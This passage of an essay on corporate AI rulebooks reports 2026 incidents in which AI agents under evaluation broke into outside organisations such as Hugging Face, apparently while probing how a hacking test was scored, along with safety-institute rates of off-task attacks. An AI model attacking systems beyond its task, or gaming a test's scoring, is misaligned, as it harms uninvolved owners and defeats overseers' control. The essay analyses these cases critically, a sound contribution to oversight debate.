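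The astronomer had no part in writing either document. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls Anthropic's constitution the most sophisticated corporate document of its kind and credits the company with taking hard questions seriously. An article in Lawfare argues that the word "constitution" borrows authority from public law for a corporate product over which Anthropic keeps the final say. OpenAI has used public comments to revise parts of its Model Spec through a process it calls Collective Alignment, but it decides which comments to adopt. Even if both companies wrote excellent rules, they would still owe outsiders an explanation of why they should be the ones to write them.

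### Outsiders who had not agreed

OpenAI admits in the Model Spec that its products don't yet fully follow it, and events in 2026 showed how large the gap can be. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that had been set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency.

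In a simulated environment, the UK's AI Security Institute has measured how often AI models attack targets outside their task. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the safeguards were missing, the figures don't show how often the public version would do this, but the newer, more capable model did it more.

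None of these systems was a powerful optimiser, and nothing suggests that any of them judged the interests of the organisations they attacked less important than a test score. The organisations would surely have refused, but that had no effect on what the agents did. An AI can predict that a computer's owner doesn't want strangers inside it and still break in if its goal gives that prediction no weight, so better simulations of people's wishes wouldn't have prevented these attacks.

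Better oversight might have caught the attack sooner. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.
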